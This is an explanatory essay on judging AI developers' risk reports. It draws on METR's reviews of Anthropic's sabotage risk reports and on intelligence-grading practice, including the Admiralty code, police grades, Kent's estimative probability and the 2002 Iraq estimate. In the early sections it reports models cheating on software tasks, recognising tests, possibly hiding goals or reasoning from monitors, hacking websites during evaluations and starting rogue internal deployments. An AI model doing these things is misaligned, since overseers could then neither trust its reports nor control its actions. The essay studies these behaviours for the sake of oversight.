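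METR came closer to listing critical assumptions with what it calls an assurance checklist. It wrote down the assumptions its assessment needed and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce its measured abilities. Another was that Anthropic knew of no reason for the chain of thought to look misleadingly innocent. METR published the list but not Anthropic's answers. It tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication.

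### A stronger model and a weaker argument

In early 2026, Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but finds much more fault with the reasoning. METR found significant problems of rigor in 8 of the 15 claims it scored, compared with 3 of 16 for Opus 4. It did not grade any claim "critical" for either model.

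METR marked its agreement as "Uncertain" for one key claim by Anthropic, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some milder misbehaviour, so it might have missed other things.

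METR added that it was more confident in the overall conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use this evidence from outside the report, but a board deciding whether to release a model doesn't have such evidence yet. METR's agreement is therefore only weak evidence that the report would have justified a release.

The review also has an example of a true statement that misleads. To show that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff, in which "0 of 16 participants" thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But according to the model's system card, three of the 16 had first said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have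 pressured them.

The figure of zero is accurate for the final answers, so in that narrow sense it has direct evidence. Anthropic left out the method, which included asking some people twice. METR graded the wording as a minor issue, but it listed the reliance on a small survey under one of its two major disagreements with the report.

METR also complained that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals. On one set of long software tasks, METR saw Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs, probably more than twice as often as the previous model, though METR says the comparison is not rigorous. Without a stated threshold, readers of Anthropic's report can't tell whether that rate is too high.

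Some of METR's grades changed because of what Anthropic told it privately. Anthropic had published results from a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected faults. A single grade for the test would have had to combine these two opposing changes.

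Anthropic revised its report on 3 March after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review in response. METR published a review of each version and recommends the one that covers the original (METR, 2026). The original is the better test of how a developer grades its own claims because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had pointed out its weaknesses.

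### Falling labels under the same verdict

Anthropic used its strong, moderate and weak labels again in April 2026, for a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers six pathways that also appear in the 2025 report, so readers can compare the labels in the two reports.

| Pathway | Opus 4, 2025: lack of inclination / monitoring | Mythos Preview, 2026: lack of inclination / monitoring |
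|---|---|---|
| Underperforming at safety research | Strong / weak | Moderate / weak |
| Targeted interference with safety research | Moderate / moderate | Moderate / moderate |
| Hidden weaknesses in code | Moderate / moderate | Moderate / moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Strong / moderate | Moderate / weak |
| Escaping the company's control | Moderate / strong | Moderate / weak |
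| Running unauthorised inside the company | Moderate / weak | Weak / weak |

No label improved, and four of the six pathways got worse. The full table for Mythos Preview, which includes other kinds of factor, has 21 labels: eleven moderate, ten weak and none strong. Yet Anthropic's overall verdict was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and the verdict on Opus 4 also included the words "very low".

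The verdict could still be right. Several moderate factors may together be enough, provided they don't all fail for the same reason, and Anthropic may have started grading more strictly. The labels also don't describe quite the same things, since for the last pathway Anthropic added a separate, moderate factor for the model's lack of harmful goals once it was running unauthorised. But nobody has said how the labels for individual factors determine the overall grade, so readers can't tell how much further those labels could fall before "very low" became "low".

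In other respects, the grading is more careful than in 2025. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos Preview had coherent misaligned goals, and it lists three possible explanations, so readers who disagree with its conclusion can see which one to dispute. Theiterated possibilities are these: the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, it has some but hid them during testing, or it has some that the tests did not bring out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic is "moderately confident" that the model did not hide anything, because it seems to lack the skill to do so reliably. The company admits some remaining risk that the tests missed something, since no assessment can cover every situation in which people will use the model.

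Anthropic also corrected the document three days after publication. The first version did not make clear how much of the system for monitoring training Anthropic's staff had attacked to find weaknesses. According to the correction, they had tested only one key component. Claims often become too strong when an author describes a test of one part in words that suggest a test of the whole.

### From "very low" to "low"

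By August 2026, Anthropic had issued a new risk report in which it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report covered models up to an internal one that Anthropic did not plan to release.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the report at length and quotes its eight main claims, which are more explicit than the three from 2025. For example, Anthropic considers severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts separately from severe misalignment that appears almost everywhere, and says it is less confident in its claim about the first. It also says its most important claim is that models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to get around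 the company's oversight without anyone noticing. If models did have such capabilities, many of the other claims would fail as well. METR had asked for this kind of statement a year earlier.

Anthropic wrote that its claims supported a rating of "very low", but that it would call the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty". A reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether Anthropic now thinks a catastrophe is more likely or is less sure of its earlier estimate. The difference matters because a developer can reduce uncertainty with better tests, while a higher risk may call for stronger safeguards or less use of the model.

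Mowshowitz doubts that the labels have strict definitions and calls the final rating "kind of vibey". He also points out that Anthropic's ratings are inconsistent. Anthropic rates the total risk "very low", but its eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total can't be lower than a risk it includes. A reader can find this inconsistency by comparing the labels, without knowing anything about the models.

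Mowshowitz's more serious objection is to the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed any widespread misbehaviour. He replies that models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. The two cases differ, because Anthropic was watching its evaluations less closely than its internal deployments. Still, many of its claims are that it looked and found nothing, and the strength of those claims depends on how often it finds problems that exist.

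Anthropic's risk reports now follow a written standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, requires the reports to explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together and to assess the overall level of risk. For the industry as a whole, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that various catastrophes will not happen. It describes the measures that such an argument will probably need, but Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

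The policy becomes stricter once AI systems can automate most AI research, because those systems might produce much of the evidence about their own safety and might be able to manipulate it. At that point, Anthropic wants "very high evidentiary standards" and plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its reports. Outside review can change how much confidence a conclusion deserves. For example, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report and had not.

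### Marking what readers can't see

Developers withhold some evidence from the public, and Anthropic marks where it has done so. In the 2025 report, Anthropic gave two general reasons for redacting text, which were that it might help someone misuse a model or that it was commercially sensitive. In one place, Anthropic says it has removed "one additional weak mitigating factor". The word "weak" shows readers how much Anthropic relies on the factor, even though they don't know what it is. A label like this can be useful when the evidence behind it is secret, if the reader trusts whoever assigned it.

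METR gave readers some reason for that trust by comparing the public version with the complete report. It considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them, how they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they removed anything material to its disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked all of them, so readers could rely on the rest of the text being complete.

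Only a few of the redactions mattered to METR's conclusions. They concerned the differences between Opus 4 and neighbouring models, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more computation it used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note that it had shared this estimate with METR. METR could not verify the estimate, so readers who rely on it are trusting Anthropic's calculation.

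For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave a reason in a footnote for each of its five redactions. METR disagreed slightly with one reason, which it thought should mention operational security as well as public safety. METR also introduced a label, "Issue resolved by private correspondence", for objections it had dropped because of something Anthropic told it. For instance, Anthropic had left out the score on one test, writing that it had no confidence in the test because its staff had not drawn out the model's full ability. METR asked for the score, learned that it was low, and withdrew the objection. The public could see that an answer existed and had satisfied the reviewers. Anthropic then added information to its revised report, and METR deleted the entry.

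The label covers only what METR chose to raise. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have published each of the other things it shared privately. Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review, an arrangement that METR disclosed and hopes to avoid in future. Anthropic did not use the veto, but METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how the model had changed since Opus 4.5.

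For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents at these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made these deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them.

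The companies could not veto this report, but they could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR does not mark each removal. Instead, the report opens with a general statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This is useful because readers most need to know whether the redactions affected the conclusions. But without marks in the text, they can't tell how much is missing or which claims it would have supported.

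METR acknowledges weaknesses in this method. METR itself decided which redactions were important. It removed some supporting details without saying where, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor very relevant. Any company could also have left the project without public notice before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, and a company with something to hide would have had the strongest reason to do so.

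### Grading the audit, or publishing the evidence

Readers who have to rely on auditors need to know how good the audit was. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the developer's claims. The level depends on how much access the auditors have and how reliable their findings would be if the developer were trying to deceive them.

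When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, it had a great deal of access to the company's documents and staff but much less protection against deception. Anthropic supplied the answers to the assurance checklist, the estimates of computation and most of the test results. METR's independent check on the checklist was one interview with one employee. There is no sign that Anthropic deceived anyone, and it volunteered several facts that weakened its own case. Still, readers should have more confidence in METR's judgment of the reasoning, which it could examine directly, than in the facts it had to accept from Anthropic.

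Cotra, by contrast, would put publishing evidence ahead of verifying claims. The staff survey supports her view. METR found the missing answers in the system card, which was already public, so any patient reader could have found them too. Mowshowitz also needed no special access to notice the inconsistency in the August report. A company that publishes its evidence gets far more readers than it could admit as auditors, and some of them will be less concerned than auditors about staying on good terms with it.

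Anthropic first answered that the pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought was negligible, which was probably wrong. Publishing that answer would not have helped, because readers had no way to correct it. Anthropic found the mistake because someone with access asked a follow-up question. When facts exist only in a company's internal records, an auditor with access to them can catch errors that the public can't.

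Neither approach works on a claim that is too vague to test. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, but METR, which had the full text and the private evidence, could not tell which tasks the company meant. It suggested that Anthropic instead state the longest task, measured in time, that the model could complete while keeping its reasoning hidden. Both an auditor and an outsider with only the published model could test that claim.

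## Source reliability and information credibility in intelligence

When METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, it could check the reasoning but had to take some of the facts on trust. Intelligence officers are usually in the same position, because much of what they know comes from agents, intercepted messages and foreign services, and they often can't check it themselves. Since the Second World War, many of them have graded each report separately for source reliability (how far to trust whoever supplied it) and information credibility (how likely this particular item is to be true). Neither grade can replace the other, since a good agent can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth.

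### The Admiralty code

The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed the system during the war. Ewen Montagu, who worked there, credited it to the division's director, John Godfrey. NATO later adopted it, so people call it either the Admiralty code or the NATO system. The wording varies between manuals, but a typical source scale looks like this:

| Grade | Source reliability | Meaning |
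|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubts; mostly valid information in the past |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubts; has provided valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubts; has provided valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information |
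| F | Reliability cannot be judged | No basis for an evaluation |

The information scale uses numbers:

| Grade | Information credibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Independent sources confirm it; logical and consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation; logical and consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
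| 4 | Doubtful | No confirmation; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | No confirmation; not logical; other information contradicts it |
| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | No basis for an evaluation |

An officer writes the two grades together, so B2 is a plausible but unconfirmed report from a source who is usually right. E1 is a report that independent sources have confirmed, even though it came from a source with a bad record.

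The source grade F and the information grade 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgment. They come last in the tables, but the worst grades are E and 5. An agent who sends a first report gets an F, honest or not, because there is no record to judge, while an agent who has been wrong gets an E. A report gets a 5 if other information counts against it and a 6 if officers have nothing to compare it with. If a reader treats an F like an E, the agency loses sources it has not yet tried.

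Grade 1 of the information scale describes how officers checked a report, whereas grades 2 to 5 describe how plausible it is, and the two can conflict. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), written for the US Army, raised the case of a few sources who confirm one another's highly improbable story. Grades 4 and 6 also overlap, because both can apply when there is no other information on the subject. Finally, the scale gives surprising reports poor grades even if they are true. A true warning of an attack nobody expected would contradict most of what was on file, so an officer following the definitions would grade it 5.

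### How British police separate seeing from hearing

UK police use a shorter code, called 3x5x2. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* sets out its three grades for the source, five for the information, and two for how other people may use the report. The police use numbers for the source and letters for the information, which is the reverse of the Admiralty code.

Staff grade a source as "reliable", "untested" or "not reliable". A reliable source must be competent and have a record of true information. The guidance is slightly contradictory about new sources, which have no record. Staff must mark a source as "not reliable" if it fails either test, but they are also supposed to mark new sources as "untested".

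The information grades differ more from the Admiralty code, because most of them describe how the source knows:

| Grade | How the source knows | When officers use it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Directly | The source witnessed it |
| B | Indirectly, with corroboration | Someone told the source, and separate A-graded intelligence supports it |
| C | Indirectly | Someone told the source |
| D | Not known | Officers have no means of assessing it, as with many anonymous tips |
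| E | Suspected to be false | Officers have a reason to think it false, and must record the reason |

A patrol officer would give an A to something seen on patrol, while a member of the public who reports something overheard might get a C.

Information graded A can still be false, since a witness can be mistaken or lying, and the reader needs the source grade to judge that. But whether a source saw something or heard about it is a question of fact, so two officers should agree on it more easily than on whether something is "probably" or "possibly" true, though this guess is untested.

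The officer who receives the information grades it after asking the source how they know it. An intelligence unit then checks the report. The text must not reveal who the source was or how close they were to the events, so the letter may be a later reader's only clue about either. An older version of the guidance, the College of Policing's *Intelligence report* (2015), included a matrix showing how much confidence to place in a report, whereas users of the Admiralty code have to combine the letter and the number themselves. The police grades have changed little since 2015, and the form in the College of Policing's *Intelligence report example (Appendix A)* (2026) still puts source and information in separate boxes.

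### How officers use the two scales

The US Army told its officers to judge the source and the information independently. In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace studied how officers did this in a field exercise. According to Samet, fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of those that did, 87% had matching source and information grades, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were graded B2.

Matching grades can be justified. Reliable sources tend to send true reports, and when an officer knows only who sent a report, the source's record is the best available estimate of whether it is true. But when three quarters of reports get the same grade, the grade does little to distinguish them. And if an officer gives a report a 2 only because the source is a B, a reader who sees "B2" may wrongly think there are two separate reasons to believe it.

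Baker and Mace then compared the grades officers gave during an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school on about 15% of source grades and 49% of information grades. A flow chart of simple questions, meant to lead officers to the right grade, made no difference.

Samet wanted to know whether the officers or the scales were at fault. The subjects were 37 Army captains near the end of a military intelligence course, 16 of whom had never used the scales before the course. The captains did the same exercises twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded another 12 for incoherent answers.

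In one exercise, the enemy was about to attack one of two camps, and the captains had two reports, each naming a different camp. The report with the better source always had the worse information grade, as in A3 against C1. Over 100 such pairs, the captains chose the report with the better information grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

In another exercise, a computer fault had erased one of a report's two grades, and the captains had to estimate the chance of each possible value. Ten of the 37 treated the scales as independent, as the manual required. The other 27 expected the missing grade to match the one they could see.

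Those 27 also misread F. They thought information from an F source was most likely to be a 6, which is reasonable, but the chances they gave the other grades fell at each step from 21% for a 5 to only 9% for a 1. They expected bad information from the source even though they had been told nothing against it. A grade listed after E evidently looks worse than E, regardless of how the manual defines it.

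The captains also estimated the chance that a report with each pair of grades was true. These are some of the averages:

| Information grade | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3 | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 38% | 25% | 14% |

Going from 1 to 5 on the information credibility scale lowered the estimate by an average of 61 percentage points, compared with 28 for going from A to E on the source reliability scale. One step down in credibility therefore lowered the estimate about as much as two steps down in reliability.

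Individual captains differed widely from these averages. One took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance that a report was true, and another took it to mean 80%. Estimates for "possibly true" had the same range. But the captains largely agreed on how to rank the 25 pairs of grades, with an average correlation of 0.89 between any two captains. The code is therefore fairly good for judging which of two reports is better supported, but poor for judging how likely either is to be true. A board deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely a claim is to be true, because even a highly ranked claim may not be likely enough for the decision.

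More than four fifths of the captains blamed any problems on how officers used the scales, not on the scales themselves. But 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

In 2023, David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and two colleagues tested whether individual analysts interpret codes consistently by showing them the same codes twice. Analysts gave more consistent answers when the grades matched, as in A1, than when they clashed, as in A5. But the measure of error tended to be smaller for probabilities near 0 or 100%, which is where most people put E5 and A1. Under a different measure, the advantage of matching grades disappeared, both in the old data and in new experiments with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. Partly clashing codes, such as A3, then got the most consistent answers. The new measure slightly penalizes extreme answers, which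 may have biased the result in the opposite direction, so it remains unclear whether matching grades make analysts more consistent.

In the new experiments, when analysts judged how accurate a report was, they mostly gave the two grades similar weight, unlike Samet's captains. When they judged how trustworthy the information was, they gave more weight to the source. They rated a report coded A5 as more trustworthy than one coded E1, although the A5 information was improbable and the E1 information was confirmed. A reviewer who asks a board whether it "trusts" a safety claim may therefore learn what the board thinks of the company rather than of the claim.

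### When several sources are one source

The top information grade depends on independent confirmation, and independence is easy to misjudge. If one agent tells a story to two others and all three report it, an analyst may count three sources when there is only one.

The credibility of a claim can depend heavily on whether its sources are independent. Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true, and each source is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent sources multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the chance to 94%. If two of the sources are only repeating the third, the odds are multiplied by just 4, which raises the chance to 50%.

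AI documents can create the same illusion. If a later safety case cites both Anthropic and METR for the estimate of training computation that METR could not verify, the figure will seem to have two sources. A journalist who quotes METR would seem to add a third. Test results can also share a source. For example, a model that kept its intentions out of its chain of thought might pass every test that relied on reading that chain of thought.

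The College of Policing tells staff to make sure corroboration does not come "from the same original source". The unit that holds the original reports can check this, but later readers often can't, because the police remove anything that could identify the source. Readers of METR's *Frontier Risk Report* have a similar problem. The four AI companies in it could anonymise their information, so a reader who finds two unattributed statements that agree can't always tell whether they came from one company or two.

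A source who is reliable on one subject may also be unreliable on another. An agent who works in a harbour might report accurately on ships for years and know nothing about the government's plans. Under the Admiralty code, the agent's B rating for reliability applies to reports on both subjects.

### Proposed repairs

Samet recommended replacing the two grades with one number for how likely a report is to be true, based on everything the analyst knows, including the source's record. The agency would still keep that record up to date to help it decide which sources to use. It could also keep a separate record for each subject a source reports on, which would deal with the case of the harbour agent.

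A number would leave less room for the kind of disagreement Samet found over "fairly reliable". It can also be checked, since about 70% of the reports that analysts rate at 70% should turn out to be true. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting officers to meet that standard, and suggested training them with feedback on their results.

A single probability doesn't show why a report is in doubt. One report may have a 50% chance of being true because nobody knows the source, and another because a reliable source contradicts the rest of the file. An analyst would investigate the source of the first and the content of the second. In a safety case, it makes sense to state the likelihood and include the grades for source reliability and information credibility in the explanation.

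Other proposals keep some of the original structure. In 2023, Icard suggested three grades for the source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) and three for the content (true, indeterminate or false), and described what each of the nine combinations means. This would help readers who don't know what to make of an A5. Irwin and Mandel drew up questions in 2019 for analysts to ask whenever they evaluate information. Mandel and Irwin have also suggested having several people grade each report and combining their answers. That could even out individual differences like those among Samet's captains, but it would not help if the same repeated story had misled all the graders. The flow chart in Baker and Mace's study failed, which is a reason to test any of these proposals before relying on it.

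### Developers, evaluators, tests and models as sources

The developer is usually the most important of the several kinds of source in an AI safety case. It knows things about a model's training that nobody else does, and it has a great deal to gain if readers believe that the model is safe. The police count motive as a possible reason to doubt a source, but a developer's motive depends on what it is claiming. Anthropic's first answer to METR about pressure on the chain of thought favoured the company. Its later correction weakened the company's case, so readers have less reason to doubt the correction. A single letter grade for Anthropic's reliability could not reflect this difference between the two statements.

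People within a company also differ in how directly they know the facts. The engineer who ran a training process knows about it first-hand, while a colleague who writes the risk report may have read only a summary. If the report says "we did not train on these tests", an outsider can't tell whether that claim comes from the engineer or the colleague. METR's interview with one employee about its assurance checklist counts as corroboration in the police sense only for matters the employee knew about first-hand. If the employee and whoever wrote the answers had both relied on the same internal memo, the interview would have added no corroboration.

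Outside evaluators have less of a stake in the answer than the developer does, though they may depend on the developer for access. They observe some things directly and learn others secondhand. METR directly observed how often Opus 4.6 cheated on a set of software tasks and read the unredacted risk reports, but it knew about training mostly from what Anthropic told it. The AI Assurance Levels grade an audit as a whole, but marking each finding as direct or indirect would show where limits on access affect the findings.

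A test can be graded as a source, just as the police grade closed-circuit television and allow for doubts about the equipment. A test has no motive, but it can still be unreliable. For example, a script may miss a correct answer because the format is unusual. A test can also work well on one model and badly on another that recognises it.

A model's own statements need more care than any of these. When a model reports what it did, such as "I ran the tests and they passed", it was in a position to know, and the developer can check the logs. Nobody can yet say with confidence how far a model's statements about its goals or reasons reflect what is going on inside it rather than the text it learned from, so a police officer would probably grade them D. A model's assurance that it has no dangerous goals is especially weak evidence, because a model that had such goals and wanted to hide them would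 say the same thing. An admission of bad intentions is stronger evidence, although the model may only be playing a part. Copies of the same model are not independent sources, however many the developer asks.

The police distinction also matters for the label "directly evidenced", because a claim can be first-hand for its author but second-hand for everyone who has to act on it. Suppose a developer's staff watched a model fail all 300 attempts at a set of hacking exercises. The failures are directly evidenced for the staff, but a regulator who reads about them has only the developer's word. To be in the same position as the staff, the regulator would need the logs or a test of its own.

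### Track records for new models and new tests

The Admiralty source scale mainly summarizes past performance, so it works best for sources who often report on matters that officers can later check. Safety claims about AI models seldom meet these conditions.

Suppose a developer has said of five models in turn that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and no catastrophe followed. This record would hardly help us tell whether the developer was careful or reckless, because even if the true risk had been 1% for each model, far more than "very low" should mean, there would still have been a 95% chance of no catastrophe.

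Smaller claims are more useful for this purpose because a risk report contains many that a reviewer with access can check, such as how many runs a test had or which version of the model the testers used. The calculation given earlier for a run of failures shows that five correct statements out of five are still compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Sixty out of sixty lower that limit to about 5%, provided that the reviewer chose them at random. The developer would then have a good record for statements of that kind, but this would be little evidence of how well it judges a model's goals.

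A new model has no track record. It may resemble its predecessor, but similar models can behave quite differently, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.4. A model's statements about itself should therefore start at F with each release, even if its developer is rated B.

A developer can build a track record for a new test by planting a known fault in a copy of a model, giving the copy to testers who don't know about the fault, and seeing how often the test finds it. Intelligence agencies can do something similar by asking an agent questions to which they already know the answers. The record covers only faults like the planted ones, in models like those copies. A test tried only on less perceptive models would still be untested on one that can recognise test scenarios, as METR suspected Opus 4.6 could.

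### What AI documents can borrow

Sources and information are worth grading separately, as long as the source doesn't grade itself. In the police system, the officer who receives the information grades the person who gave it. Readers would learn nothing from a developer calling itself "usually reliable" in its own risk report. An outside reviewer could grade the developer instead, for example by giving one grade for its statements about training and another for its test results.

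AI documents also need a way to write "cannot be judged". A separate mark would be better for this than the last letter of a scale, which Samet's captains read as the worst grade. The mark should come with a note of what is missing and who could supply it, which would also make it harder to use the mark as what Samet called an "easy way out" of a difficult evaluation.

The distinction between direct and indirect knowledge is the easiest to apply to AI safety cases. An author usually knows whether a fact came from the logs, a colleague or another organisation, and can briefly say so. If an author calls a claim confirmed, the document should also name the original source of each confirmation. If a source is secret, a reviewer with access can at least state whether the confirmations have different origins.

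The grades from 1 to 5 are less suitable. Readers disagree about what the grades mean, and reports that fit what is already on file get better ones. An early report that calculator hacking was common would have looked improbable, because OpenAI's forecast had put the rate far too low. Safety teams need to see reports like that quickly, but a low credibility grade would have given them a reason to put it aside.

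## Likelihood and confidence in intelligence estimates

The Admiralty code grades single reports. When intelligence analysts combine many reports into a judgment, such as whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, they should also give readers a likelihood and a level of analytic confidence. *Likelihood* is how probable the analysts think the claim is. *Analytic confidence* is how well they think the evidence and reasoning support that judgment.

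A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can give that figure with high confidence. If someone asks a safety team whether a new model could disable its own monitoring, and nobody has studied the question, a team member with no reason to lean either way might also say 50%, but with low confidence. Someone who had to bet on both today would treat the two figures the same, but someone who could wait would not, because a week of tests might move the second figure to 5% or 95%, while another thousand tosses would leave the coin at 50%. Calling both figures "uncertain" in a report would hide this difference from the people deciding whether to wait.

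### Kent's odds and the tables that followed

In March 1951, US intelligence warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A State Department official later asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, and the official had assumed a much lower one. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. They had all agreed to the phrase, but the probabilities they had meant by it ranged from 20% to 80%.

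Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), proposed tying a few phrases to fixed odds. He and a colleague had first tried eleven phrases, but their evidence could not support such fine distinctions, so they cut the list to five. The US and UK governments now use seven bands each:

| Kent, 1964 | US standard | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5 | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% |
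| | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 50%, give or take 10 | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probable: 75%, give or take 12 | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% |
| | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
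| Almost certain: 93%, give or take 6 | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% or more |

Kent kept "possible" out of his table. He wanted analysts to use it only for important matters on which they could give no odds. He also wanted them never to strengthen it with an adjective, as in "serious possibility", a rule that the UK's term "realistic possibility" breaks.

Kent also described three kinds of statement, using the example of an officer explaining an aerial photograph. The officer first says that there is a new airfield, which the photograph shows directly. The second statement, that the airfield is almost certainly military, is inferred from strong circumstantial evidence, such as the aircraft parked on it. The third, that the owners will probably lengthen the runway, is a guess about a decision they might not have made yet. These kinds of statement are close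 to the labels "directly evidenced", "inferred" and "unknown", except that Kent let the officer attach "probably" to the guess.

The US table comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which has since had minor amendments. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the directive. The directive also requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions. If an argument depends on an assumption, or an assumption fills an important gap, the analyst should state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, the analyst should also name indicators, findings that would change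 the judgment.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to merge the two into a single degree of certainty. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule.

Defence Intelligence, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, developed the first version of the British yardstick in the early 2000s, according to the UK government. Analysts now add a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, as the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out. They base it on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. With the rating, they explain in writing the source of the remaining uncertainty, its effect and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. The government's *PHIA Common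 Analytical Standards* (2025) also requires analysts to separate judgments that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions, a distinction that would suit safety cases well.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

US agencies wrote a notorious estimate in under three weeks in the autumn of 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise a war with Iraq. Its *Key Judgments* (National Intelligence Council, 2002) stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A list at the end sorted some of the judgments by confidence level and marked this one "high".

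Nobody had defined the confidence levels, so "high confidence" might have meant that the claim was 90% likely, or that it was 60% likely and most analysts agreed on that estimate. One item on the list, at moderate confidence, combined a claim about the present (Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet) with a forecast (it was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009), although the evidence for the two was quite different. The low-confidence items included "When Saddam would use weapons of mass destruction", which is a question rather than a claim, so a confidence level could not apply to it.

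Searchers did not find the weapons after the invasion. In 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee published a review of whether the intelligence had supported the judgments, rather than whether they were true, and found that most of the major ones were overstated or unsupported. Most of what analysts knew dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. They also knew that Iraq had lied to inspectors and was trying to import equipment with both civilian and military uses. They did not know whether Iraq had kept its old weapons, whether many of its attempts to get the equipment had succeeded, or what the equipment was for. They thought Iraq had kept the weapons and was making more, which the committee considered reasonable given the government's history. Their mistake was to write that Iraq "has" the weapons, which presented this belief as knowledge.

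The committee gave the name "layering" to a related fault, in which analysts build a new judgment mainly on earlier judgments and leave out the doubts attached to them. The estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at up to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the previous year. That rested largely on a judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002. This in turn rested largely on a judgment that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a *possible* sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. A reader of the estimate saw a growing arsenal and could not have known how much of it depended on a truck. (If three links in a chain are each 80% likely given the one before, the whole chain is only about 51% likely.)

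Even where the estimate admitted uncertainty, it suggested only that the truth was worse than it described. According to the estimate, analysts were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's programmes because Iraq was hiding the rest. It did not explain that they might be seeing little because little existed.

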